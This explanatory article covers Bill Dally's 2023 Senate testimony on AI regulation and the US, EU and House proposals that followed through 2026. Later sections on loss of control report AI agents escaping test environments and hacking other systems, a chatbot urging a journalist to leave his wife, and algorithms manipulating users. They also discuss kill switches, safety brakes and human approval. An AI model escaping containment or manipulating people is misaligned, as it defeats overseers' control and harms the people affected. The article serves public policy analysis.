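# Bill Dally's September 2023 Senate testimony on AI regulation

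## The hearing, the witnesses and the proposed law

On 12 September 2023, Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, testified on artificial intelligence legislation before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He told the senators that they could effectively regulate what people use AI for, but would find it hard to regulate who creates it. He dismissed the fear of an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI) as science fiction. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also said that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development, meaning an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control who builds AI.

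The hearing was the subcommittee's third on AI that year. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in May. They questioned academics and industry leaders in July. By September the two senators had a one-page plan for a law and wanted reactions to it. Dally testified alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The session lasted a little over two and a quarter hours, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

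### NVIDIA and its chief scientist

Dally joined NVIDIA in January 2009 after twelve years at Stanford University, where he had chaired the computer science department. Blumenthal mentioned more than 250 papers, 120 patents and four textbooks when introducing him. At NVIDIA he led a research group of more than 300 people. Smith's job, by contrast, was to represent Microsoft in public on technology and society, and he had much more experience as a witness.

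NVIDIA began in 1993 as one of dozens of startups making 3D graphics hardware for computer games. It introduced its main product, the graphics processing unit (GPU), in 1999. A GPU does many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through them largely in sequence. In 2006 the company released CUDA, a software platform that let researchers program GPUs for work other than graphics, and some of them found that the chips suited neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI. Dally wrote in *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023) that the turning point came in 2012, when researchers trained an image-recognition model called AlexNet on 14 million images with just two NVIDIA GPUs and won the field's main contest by a wide margin. OpenAI later used thousands of NVIDIA GPUs for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT.

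By 2023 NVIDIA was selling GPUs and computing systems built around them, along with more than 300 libraries of ready-made code for CUDA. Dally said that over 40,000 companies and over 4 million developers used its platforms. He gave no figure for NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market, which would have been more relevant to his claim about chokepoints. The company has since grown considerably, and a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) describes it as the world's biggest.

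In *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Blumenthal's office gave only a general reason for inviting a chip company to the hearing, saying that executives and experts would help to shape the legislation. The senators' plan suggests a more specific reason, because it called for limits on exports of AI hardware. Smith listed NVIDIA's GPUs first among the technologies in which the United States led the world, before cloud computing and the large models themselves. NVIDIA also made AI models, including a language model called NeMo and an image generator called Picasso. A law on model makers would therefore have affected it both directly and through its customers.

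Developers train a model by running a very large amount of calculation, or compute, over a body of data. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some companies guard their weights, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Deployment comes later, when somebody uses the trained model in a product or service. A law can regulate any of these stages, and much of the disagreement at the hearing was about which one it should regulate.

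### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their plan on 8 September, four days before the hearing. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). His office published the plan as a one-page text with five parts.

The first part proposes that companies should need a government licence to develop either "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for use in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time. These companies would have to register with a new oversight body, independent of the industry, and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and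 the reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with other authorities, perhaps including state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on employment, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

This wording moves from registration to licensing without specifying which act needs permission, which could be training a model, releasing it or selling access to it. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), interpreted the plan as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. Blumenthal's summary at the hearing, a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", supports that reading. But the requirement to test before deployment would fit a licence to release a model just as well.

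People in the field generally use "frontier model" to mean a general-purpose model at or beyond the limit of current ability, and Smith used the term for the most advanced models. Dally used it only for future systems that would "vastly exceed" anything available in 2023, and he expressly excluded ChatGPT. By his definition, the senators, who gave GPT-4 as their example, were proposing to license models that were well short of the frontier and that millions of people had already tried.

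The second part deals with liability. The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court if their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other recognised harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms directly, such as sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

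The third part of the proposal, on national security, was the one that concerned NVIDIA's main business. The senators wanted to use export controls (government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad) and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries engaged in gross human rights violations.

The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means, and a public database would record serious failures. The last part, on protecting consumers and children, would require companies using AI for consequential decisions to give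 notice and offer human review. It would also give people control over their personal data in AI systems and set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

### Smith and Hartzog

Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, called the framework "a strong and positive step" and backed its licensing regime. In the hearing he described a licence as "indispensable" for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications, though insufficient for everything else, and thought it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared this to aviation, where a regulator certifies a new aircraft before an airline may fly it. He also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the power grid, so that operators could always shut it off, and licences for the data centres that host such systems. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are,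 as banks do. The main addition he asked for was more attention to the good that AI could do in government services. Microsoft had interests here as an AI developer and data centre operator, and Smith acknowledged the danger of a licence so demanding that only a few big companies could get one.

Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, classed the usual remedies of transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and individual control over data as "half measures". He considered them necessary, but harmful if they persuade lawmakers that nothing more is needed. Bias mitigation falls short, he argued, because people disagree over what makes a system fair, so a company left to itself will pick a definition that suits it. He added that a system that works equally well on everyone may be more attractive to those who want to watch or manipulate people, because it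 is a better tool. He asked Congress to hold developers responsible for defective design, as product liability law does with manufacturers, and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies that hold power over people through AI. He would ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. He rejected the idea that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users, which put him at odds with Dally, whose proposals dealt almost entirely with use.

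### The White House pledges and the Schumer forum

On the day of the hearing, NVIDIA also agreed to a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Seven companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, had accepted them in July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the second group as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights against theft. They also agreed to share information about risks, make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Finally, they promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, research social risks, and use AI against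 problems such as cancer and climate change.

Much of this overlaps with the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which would have made several of the promises legal duties. The White House announced no penalty for breaking the promises and presented them as an interim step before government action. They concern AI systems, so they applied to NVIDIA's models but placed no condition on its chip sales. Dally called them "a solid start", and Smith wanted laws to build on them. Hartzog's complaint that companies find ethical principles easy to adopt and costly to honour applies fairly directly to these promises.

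The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a closed meeting between senators, technology executives and some representatives of civil society. The expected guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Altman. NVIDIA, whose chief scientist, Dally, had testified at the public hearing, announced on its blog that its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, would also attend. Schumer said afterwards that everyone present had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, according to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. This agreement committed them to little, because it left open what that role should be.

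### Who questioned Dally

Seven senators attended the hearing, and five of them questioned Dally. Blumenthal asked how to keep AI under human control and how to deal with deepfakes in elections, and later discussed chips with him. Dally preferred disclosure to a ban for election content, arguing that AI-generated content is speech and that a ban would set a dangerous precedent. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether consumers have a right to know that a "robot" made what they are seeing, and who owns the robot. Dally said consumers should be told in most cases that content is AI-generated. He said he would probably want to know the owner too, but was unsure that the law should require it. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him on where a licensing requirement should begin, and Dally responded with his fullest statement on regulating uses of AI.

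Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, questioned Dally in both rounds. She began with telephone scams that imitate a relative's voice. Dally recommended combining watermarks on synthetic material with provenance systems, in which a camera or recorder signs what it captures so that others can verify it. In the second round she raised NVIDIA's partnership with Getty Images, announced that March, to train image generators on Getty's library. Dally replied that NVIDIA "did not just scrape a bunch of images off the web" and that the people who supplied the pictures were paid when customers used Picasso. He thought this was a good model for the industry. Asked what else the company did for safety, he mentioned software that blocks inappropriate prompts and answers, and documents recording where a model came from and what data went into it. NVIDIA also tested some models for bias, for example by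 checking whether they assumed a doctor was a man.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, called on Dally only because she had noticed him "shaking his head in agreement" while Smith and Hartzog discussed surveillance and misuse by foreign governments. He said NVIDIA had to be very careful about its customers and tried to sell to people with good commercial purposes, and Blackburn did not ask how the company checked this.

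Mazie Hirono of Hawaii directed her questions to the other two witnesses. Hawley asked Dally no oral questions. He spent his time questioning Smith about the minimum age of 13 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the storage of children's data, job losses in fast food, and Microsoft's research centres in China. At one point Smith remarked that there were other witnesses. Hawley considered China the greatest threat to American security, so it is odd that he did not question Dally, who works for the chip company Nvidia. Dally also answered written questions for the record.

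The press, like Hawley, paid more attention to Smith than to Dally. The Hill's *Hawley presses Microsoft president over minimum age for AI-powered chatbot* and KUOW's *I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig* covered Hawley's clash with Smith. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) focused on Smith's support for licences and did not name Dally. Duball and LaCasse's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, written for an association of privacy professionals, did quote Dally, but on provenance and watermarks. Just Security referred to him only as NVIDIA's chief scientist and misattributed to Smith his remark that academics and entrepreneurs should be able to deploy models "without huge barriers". Dally's claims about science fiction and chokepoints drew more notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers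 who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, where the digest *Congressional Hearing Oversight of A.I* gave both as his main positions.

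## Regulating uses of AI rather than the making of models

Dally based his case for regulating uses of AI on existing laws. In his written statement, he pointed out that a company offering a medical chatbot must comply with Food and Drug Administration rules. An employer must obey discrimination law whether or not AI helped with the hiring, and lenders get no exemption for using AI tools. Fields such as medicine, aviation, banking and engineering already require licences because bad work can do serious harm, so he thought AI services in those fields should need licences too. Services that could do less harm would face lighter rules. He said start-ups, including those working on foundation models (large models on which other products are built), "can and should be regulated as any other business".

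Dally was more cautious in person than in his written statement. He wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", but told the senators that they "could be" subject to enhanced licensing and certification "when necessary". He also said at the hearing that existing law covers "many uses" of AI, whereas he had written without qualification that it covers AI's uses. He thus allowed that the law might have gaps, but committed himself to less about filling them. No senator asked about the change. Hawley later asked him in writing what legislation would keep the United States ahead in AI. Dally (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied without mentioning licences that policy should let every industry benefit from AI and keep foreign markets open to American firms.

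Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal answered the claim that existing laws are enough by saying that rules on airline and drug safety do not remove the need for rules on cars and medical devices. That is a good reply to someone who wants no new law at all, but Dally's position was milder. On applications, it was close to that of Microsoft's Smith, who used the same example of a bank that must not discriminate in its lending and wrote that "we just need to apply the laws we already have".

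Smith disagreed with Dally about the models that applications are built on. Most models do one job, such as translating text, and Smith saw no need for new legislation on those. But a few can do so many things, and are so hard to predict, that he wanted their developers to need a licence. Dally's scheme has a gap here, because no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model until somebody builds it into a medical or banking product.

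Dally did treat the largest future models as a special case. He urged care in developing and deploying them, and asked policymakers to work with industry on the concerns they raise. NVIDIA went further in its account of his testimony, calling it "a natural role for regulators" to make sure such models are accurate and safe. But Dally had excluded ChatGPT from his definition of a frontier model because users had already explored its abilities and limits. By that reasoning, a model stops being a frontier model once the public has used it long enough. A law on frontier models as he defined them would therefore have to apply at or before release, when there are no uses to regulate yet.

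### Ossoff's search for a dividing line

Ossoff focused on how a statute should define the models it covers. He asked Smith whether it should apply to whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment, or to every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said that people across industry, government and academia were still working on that question. He supposed that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well, and said it was fairly easy to regulate because so few models like it existed. But an academic might build an open-source model that did only four things well and needed far fewer GPUs and less data. Smith said that this model would need safety controls too if it could help someone create a virus that spread around the planet.

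Ossoff then asked whether the licence would permit training a model, selling access to it, or buying and deploying it. Smith said mostly deploying. Ossoff saw that this could mean either that Microsoft might need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or that the model might need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith meant the second, and imagined that a future "GPT-12" would need a safety certificate before release, as a new aircraft does. He also suggested that developers might have to tell an oversight body when a training run begins and ends. In his written testimony, he added advance notice of large runs and assessments to find dangerous capabilities. Even his licence to deploy would have imposed duties on developers while they were still making the model.

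When Ossoff asked Dally which "standard, or metric, or definition of power" should determine who needs a licence, Dally first spoke of balancing the risks of a model against keeping the United States ahead. Ossoff reminded him that legislation would have to define its scope in words. Dally then distinguished models by their use. He said a model that determines a medical procedure carries a high risk to the patient, while one that controls the temperature of a building may waste some power or leave people uncomfortable. He said the law should regulate the things that have "high consequences if the model goes awry".

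This rule is workable for products with a settled purpose, and unlike a rule based on computing power, it can treat the same model differently in a hospital and in a thermostat. It does not help much with a chatbot that people use for everything. Smith's scheme would require the developer of a powerful chatbot to get a licence before releasing it. Dally's would first require a licence when a clinic or a bank put the model to work, so licensing would not apply to someone who asked the chatbot for help with a virus.

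### Copying weights and training models

Ossoff's last question was about a model that could help an unsophisticated user make weapons of mass destruction. He said such a model would be easy to carry once trained, and he could not see how anyone would police it without international law and an inconceivable level of internet surveillance. Hartzog shared the worry about surveillance. Dally agreed that models are portable. He said the parameters of even very large ones would fit "on a large USB drive", and people could train them in a data centre anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments can effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but will struggle to regulate their creation, "because if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". In his written statement, he said the AI genie "is already out of the bottle" and noted that AI algorithms are widely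 published and that many development tools and foundation models are open source.

The numbers for GPT-3 support the point about portability. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020), who introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave its size as 175 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, a common way of storing them, the weights take up

175 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 350 × 10⁹ bytes, or 350 GB.

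The model's weights fit on a 512 GB USB drive, and copying them at 400 MB a second would take about 15 minutes. Running the model is harder, since the weights alone would fill the memory of five 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

Training it was a much bigger job. Brown and colleagues put the compute at 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. NVIDIA's specification for the A100, a chip it introduced in 2020, gives a peak of 312 × 10¹² such operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of the peak, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ a second. Then training takes

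3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, or about 29,000 GPU-days.

Training the model on a thousand A100s would take about a month. An operation of that size needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and a supplier who knows where the chips went. A government can find out about all of these, whereas copying a model file leaves far less evidence.

This weakens Dally's conclusion. A copied model used in private is as hard to police as it was to stop at the border. Rules on use bind hospitals, banks and airlines, which operate openly and can lose their licences. For the most capable models, creation is the stage that involves the fewest companies and the most visible equipment. Dally's argument is stronger for smaller models. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch, and a regulator watching for very large training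 runs would miss Smith's academic with the four-skill model.

Dally also had a political reason for not regulating the making of models. He wanted AI tools to be "widely available to everyone, not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms", and a licence costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Microsoft. Smith accepted this danger and asked Congress to consider how licensing would affect open-source models. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in wide access, since more developers meant more buyers for its GPUs, but the concern about concentration is still reasonable. Wide access also carries a risk. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them, so if the model turns out to help someone make a virus, a rule on the developer could have helped only before publication.

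### Labels and bans

Dally also wanted light rules for AI-generated content, preferring labels and provenance systems to bans. Kennedy had a bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would give consumers the right to know both that a "robot" made something and who owns the robot. Smith was more willing than Dally to accept both rights, with a possible exception for anonymous political speech, and reminded Kennedy that the Federalist Papers first appeared under a pseudonym.

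Klobuchar and Hawley went further, joining Senators Susan Collins and Chris Coons on the day of the hearing to introduce a bill banning deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Hartzog supported prohibiting such deceptive advertisements, though he was wary of banning political speech in general, and he considered disclosure alone a half measure. When Blumenthal asked the witnesses about bans, Smith described a video of a real speech by a presidential candidate in which someone had used AI to change the words. He preferred relabelling the video to taking it down, because he did not want Microsoft to act as a censor. Blumenthal objected that campaigns move in minutes and hours, so a correction can arrive too late.

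Labelling is also hard to reconcile with leaving model makers alone. The software that generates an image has to add the watermark, so a duty to watermark falls largely on its developers, and anyone running an open-weight model on a private computer can remove the step. Provenance does not depend on the forger's cooperation, because the camera signs the genuine picture. But it leaves viewers unsure about everything without a signature, including most recordings made before such cameras existed.

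### Later laws and proposals

American policy soon departed from Dally's division between regulating uses and regulating the making of models. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which partly addressed Smith's worry about small but dangerous models. Four senators later proposed federal oversight of frontier AI hardware, development and deployment (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

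In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 320 times the figure for GPT-3. On the assumptions used above, that much computation would take 100,000 A100s about three months, though newer chips would be faster. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

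The bill is milder than the 2023 licensing proposal in that it sets no safety standard a model must meet before deployment. It makes deployment depend on developers taking part in its program and supplying information, although Nextgov described it as barring deployment until a model meets safety criteria. Licensing appears only among the options the Energy Department would consider in a later plan for permanent oversight.

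The bill's definitions are less favorable to Dally's position. The bill covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, and it counts releasing open weights as deployment. A developer that trained a system abroad would still be banned from deploying it untested in American commerce. But the bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without breaching the ban.

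In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addressed internal use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He would let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would directly regulate the making of models, including at Amodei's own company. Dally's scheme does not provide for such rules, because the risk they address arises before there is a customer, a sector or a product.

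The European Union regulates models as well as uses. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. These powers concern sales in Europe, so a developer cannot escape them by training elsewhere. It can decline to sell in Europe, a weaker form of the flight that Dally predicted.

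One House proposal used a distinction like Dally's for a different purpose, to divide authority between the states and the federal government. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years and set up a federal centre to write voluntary standards. ArcaMax reported that state laws on the use or deployment of models would survive. The states would therefore keep authority over uses of AI, which Dally thought governments could regulate well. The federal government would take over model development, which he thought governments could not regulate well, and attach few binding duties to it.

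Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it in July 2026 with a stricter bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Larger developers would face more duties, such as independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That partly answers Dally's concern for start-ups. Large developers would be listed in a public register and would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

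The bill would also let the government restrict a frontier model in an emergency, when the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The developer could demand a rapid hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. So a company would not need permission in advance, as it would under a licence, but the government could restrict the model itself, whatever its use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a similar power, together with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

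Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, though it gave the government 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act before a recess lasting past the November elections. Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need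 Trump's signature. Federal law has not yet tested Dally's claim that the creation of models is hard to regulate.

### NVIDIA and open models in 2026

NVIDIA's public argument has become more combative since Dally's testimony. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, urged policymakers to avoid restrictions based on scenarios that had not happened, and to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives. He said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. Huang thus turned Dally's worry about concentration into a criticism of rivals' motives. He named no company, and NVIDIA supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, which have pressed Washington to take the risks of advanced models seriously. In the remarks Axios published, he proposed nothing like the licences for high-risk services that Dally had suggested.

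The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of developing its Kimi model by training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a technique called distillation. He also said that Moonshot had probably used NVIDIA chips. Dally was right that developers elsewhere would build capable models and give them away, and an American licence would not stop them. But if Kratsios is right about Kimi, controls on who can use the leading American models would affect how quickly some of those developers catch up.

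## Whether AI could escape human control

Dally wrote in his statement, and repeated at the hearing, that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He claimed that people would not lose control of AI, but he did not say that AGI was impossible or that AI was harmless.

Dally argued that an AI can do only the tasks its developers choose and train it to perform. He said it stays where they put it and can affect only what people connect its outputs to. People can also require human approval before an AI's output takes effect in any activity they choose. He concluded that people will always decide how much power to hand over, and that AI models "will never seize power by themselves".

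Dally wrote that AI is "a software program, not a nuclear reactor". He gave the example of an AI that answers typed questions. It might be able to explain how to fly an aircraft or run a power grid, but its answers go to a screen, and it cannot take over either one.

This described 2023 well enough, when nobody had built AGI and chatbots mostly produced text for people to read. But "always" and "never" make the claim a forecast, which depends on every step of the argument continuing to hold as models improve.

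### Human in the loop and safety brakes

Blumenthal remembered the claim as one about autonomous AI and replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". He asked how to prevent that, and how to deal with a fear that was widespread whether or not the facts supported it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Dally corrected him, saying he had meant AGI that gets out of control, not autonomous systems, which people already use in self-driving vehicles. He said any critical application should have a human in the loop. He argued that a program can do no harm if its output isn't connected to anything dangerous, and that where grievous harm is possible, a person should stand between the output and the action. He thought that with this precaution, AI would not shut down the power grid or make aircraft fall out of the sky.

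The correction weakened the remedy. A self-driving car can kill someone, and nobody approves its steering and braking in advance. A driver or remote operator may be able to step in, but that differs from prior approval and depends on the person noticing in time.

Approval also becomes expensive as systems speed up. If an AI takes one action every ten seconds and a careful check takes thirty, an hour of the AI's actions takes three hours to check. The company would need three people to supervise one AI, and would be tempted to have them check less.

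Smith also spoke of science fiction, but more cautiously. He wanted to make sure the threats people worry about stay fictional, and thought the law would have to help. In his written testimony, he compared his proposed safety brakes to the one Elisha Otis devised to catch a falling lift. Regulators would first decide which systems need a brake, starting with highly capable AI that affects large networks, handles physical inputs and outputs, runs at least partly on its own, and could do large-scale harm if it failed. Developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Operators would have to test the brake regularly and prove they could use it. The licensed data centre running the AI would provide another brake in case the first one failed.

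With a brake, an AI can act without approval but people can still stop it, so brakes suit systems that are too fast for Dally's remedy to be practical. But Smith's brakes would go only on systems that people had knowingly put in charge of infrastructure, so they would not cover an AI that broke into a power grid's computers.

### The warnings of July 2023

Seven weeks earlier, on 25 July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed to the subcommittee a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, Blumenthal said that an AI model spreading like a virus sounded a bit like science fiction, but that brakes could still be very important.

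Russell's main worry was that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives. Companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, he said, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. Developers do not know what objectives large language models have. He thought the models probably absorb human goals while learning to imitate people.

Russell also compared AI with nuclear power, a comparison that undercuts Dally's contrast between the two. Reactor designers once had to show that their design would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and Russell said the standard had since risen to 10 million. He said they made that progress by understanding the materials and designs, while the understanding of AI was still at an early stage. The fact that AI is only software offers little reassurance if nobody can do a comparable calculation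 for it.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research helped found modern AI, told the senators that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He found even five years worrying, because preparations would take longer. In his view, a system's danger depends on who has access to it, whether it acts as people intend, how intellectually powerful it is, and how far its actions reach. Dally's argument is mostly about reach, but Bengio also counted indirect reach through the actions of people. A chatbot with no connection to a power grid can still affect it by persuading or helping someone who works on it.

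Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be able to help with biological attacks within two to three years. He expected the risks from truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, software that used existing chatbots to take actions on the internet, Amodei said that such systems did not work very well yet but might be "a taste of the future". He added that they repurposed chatbots that nobody had designed as agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own).

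### NVIDIA's safeguards

Dally cited NVIDIA's own precautions, and the voluntary commitments it had just joined, as evidence that companies could manage the risks. The main precaution was NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that developers add to a language model. He told Klobuchar that NVIDIA used it on its own model, NeMo, to block responses to inappropriate prompts and to catch offensive answers before users saw them.

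Such a filter can make a chatbot safer without changing the model inside. The model may still have harmful tendencies, which is why its answers are checked. A filter also works best on foreseen problems. Smith described similar protections around Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Hawley reminded him that in February 2023 it had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had not anticipated this use, and that the company had fixed the problem by the next day. A repair that quick may still come too late if an AI is operating machinery, though it is good enough for an embarrassing conversation.

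NVIDIA's model cards, which record a model's origin and training data, help a customer judge whether the model suits a purpose, but they cannot list an ability that nobody has discovered. The company's tests depended on how a model would be used. Besides testing for bias, it checked that BioNeMo, a variant that Dally said the medical profession used, gave safe advice. Such tests can reveal bad answers but provide little evidence of whether a model would resist correction or try to copy itself. Blumenthal had noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were already considering self-replication in their tests. Dally said NVIDIA took other measures and offered Klobuchar a full list, but she moved on.

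Dally also mentioned internal guidance on managing the risks of NVIDIA's models. He called it comprehensive but did not describe its contents, so his testimony is not evidence that it worked. These precautions were sensible for the models NVIDIA made in 2023, but they dealt mainly with the quality of a model's answers, which has little to do with whether people could control a much more capable system.

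### Abilities that nobody planned

Dally's statement casts doubt on the idea that an AI can do only what people train it to do. Just before the passage on science fiction, he warned that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He said developers should therefore not release them until they were safe and did exactly what people wanted. In his opening remarks at the hearing, he gave the reassurance but left out this warning.

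The two passages are compatible, because Dally admitted that nobody may be able to predict everything a model will do, and he relied on how people build and connect the model to limit the damage. But if training can produce abilities that nobody expected or noticed, then controlling how a model is built does little to limit the damage, and his argument depends almost entirely on how the model is connected.

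Dally's account of training also fits language models poorly. On a London panel with him, Bengio and other AI pioneers in November 2025, Yann LeCun said that developers train a language model to predict the next word, but that this is "not really a task", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He described it as a way for the model to learn a good representation of its data. Developers then have to find out what the model can do with what it has learned. They can train it further to encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest, but they do not start with a list of tasks and teach it only those.

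### Agents and their connections

On the same panel, Bengio said that people should stop calling these systems language models, because developers were turning them into agents that interact with people through dialogue but "more and more with a computing infrastructure". In 2026, an agent may write and run code, browse the web and use its owner's accounts. It can issue a command that a computer carries out at once, whereas somebody has to read a chatbot's answer before acting on it.

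Dally wrote that an AI "resides exactly where we put it". Anthropic and OpenAI have both since disclosed that AI agents got out of the test environments where people had put them and hacked other systems. Reuters reported these disclosures in December 2026, in an article on a Bloomberg story about a planned European investigation.

Dally's claim that an AI can affect only what its outputs connect to depends on what "connected" means. The disclosures contradict the claim if the word covers only links that people set up on purpose. Dally's defenders could reply that the agents could not have got out without some connection. That is true, but it expands the word to cover every route that a capable program can find through a flawed network. In that sense the claim is also true of a computer virus, so it offers no reassurance about AI.

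Dally's position is stronger on other grounds. People built these agents, gave them tools and ran them on networked computers, and could have given them fewer tools and less access. An agent that breaks out of a test also falls far short of an AI that nobody can switch off, and no AI takeover has occurred.

That supports Dally's conclusion for the present, but not necessarily his reasons. He expected people to stay in control because of how they build and connect AI. They may also have stayed in control because agents have not yet been capable enough to escape permanently. Amodei saw little danger in AutoGPT in 2023 because it did not work very well, and that kind of safety disappears as agents improve.

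### Who decides how much power to give

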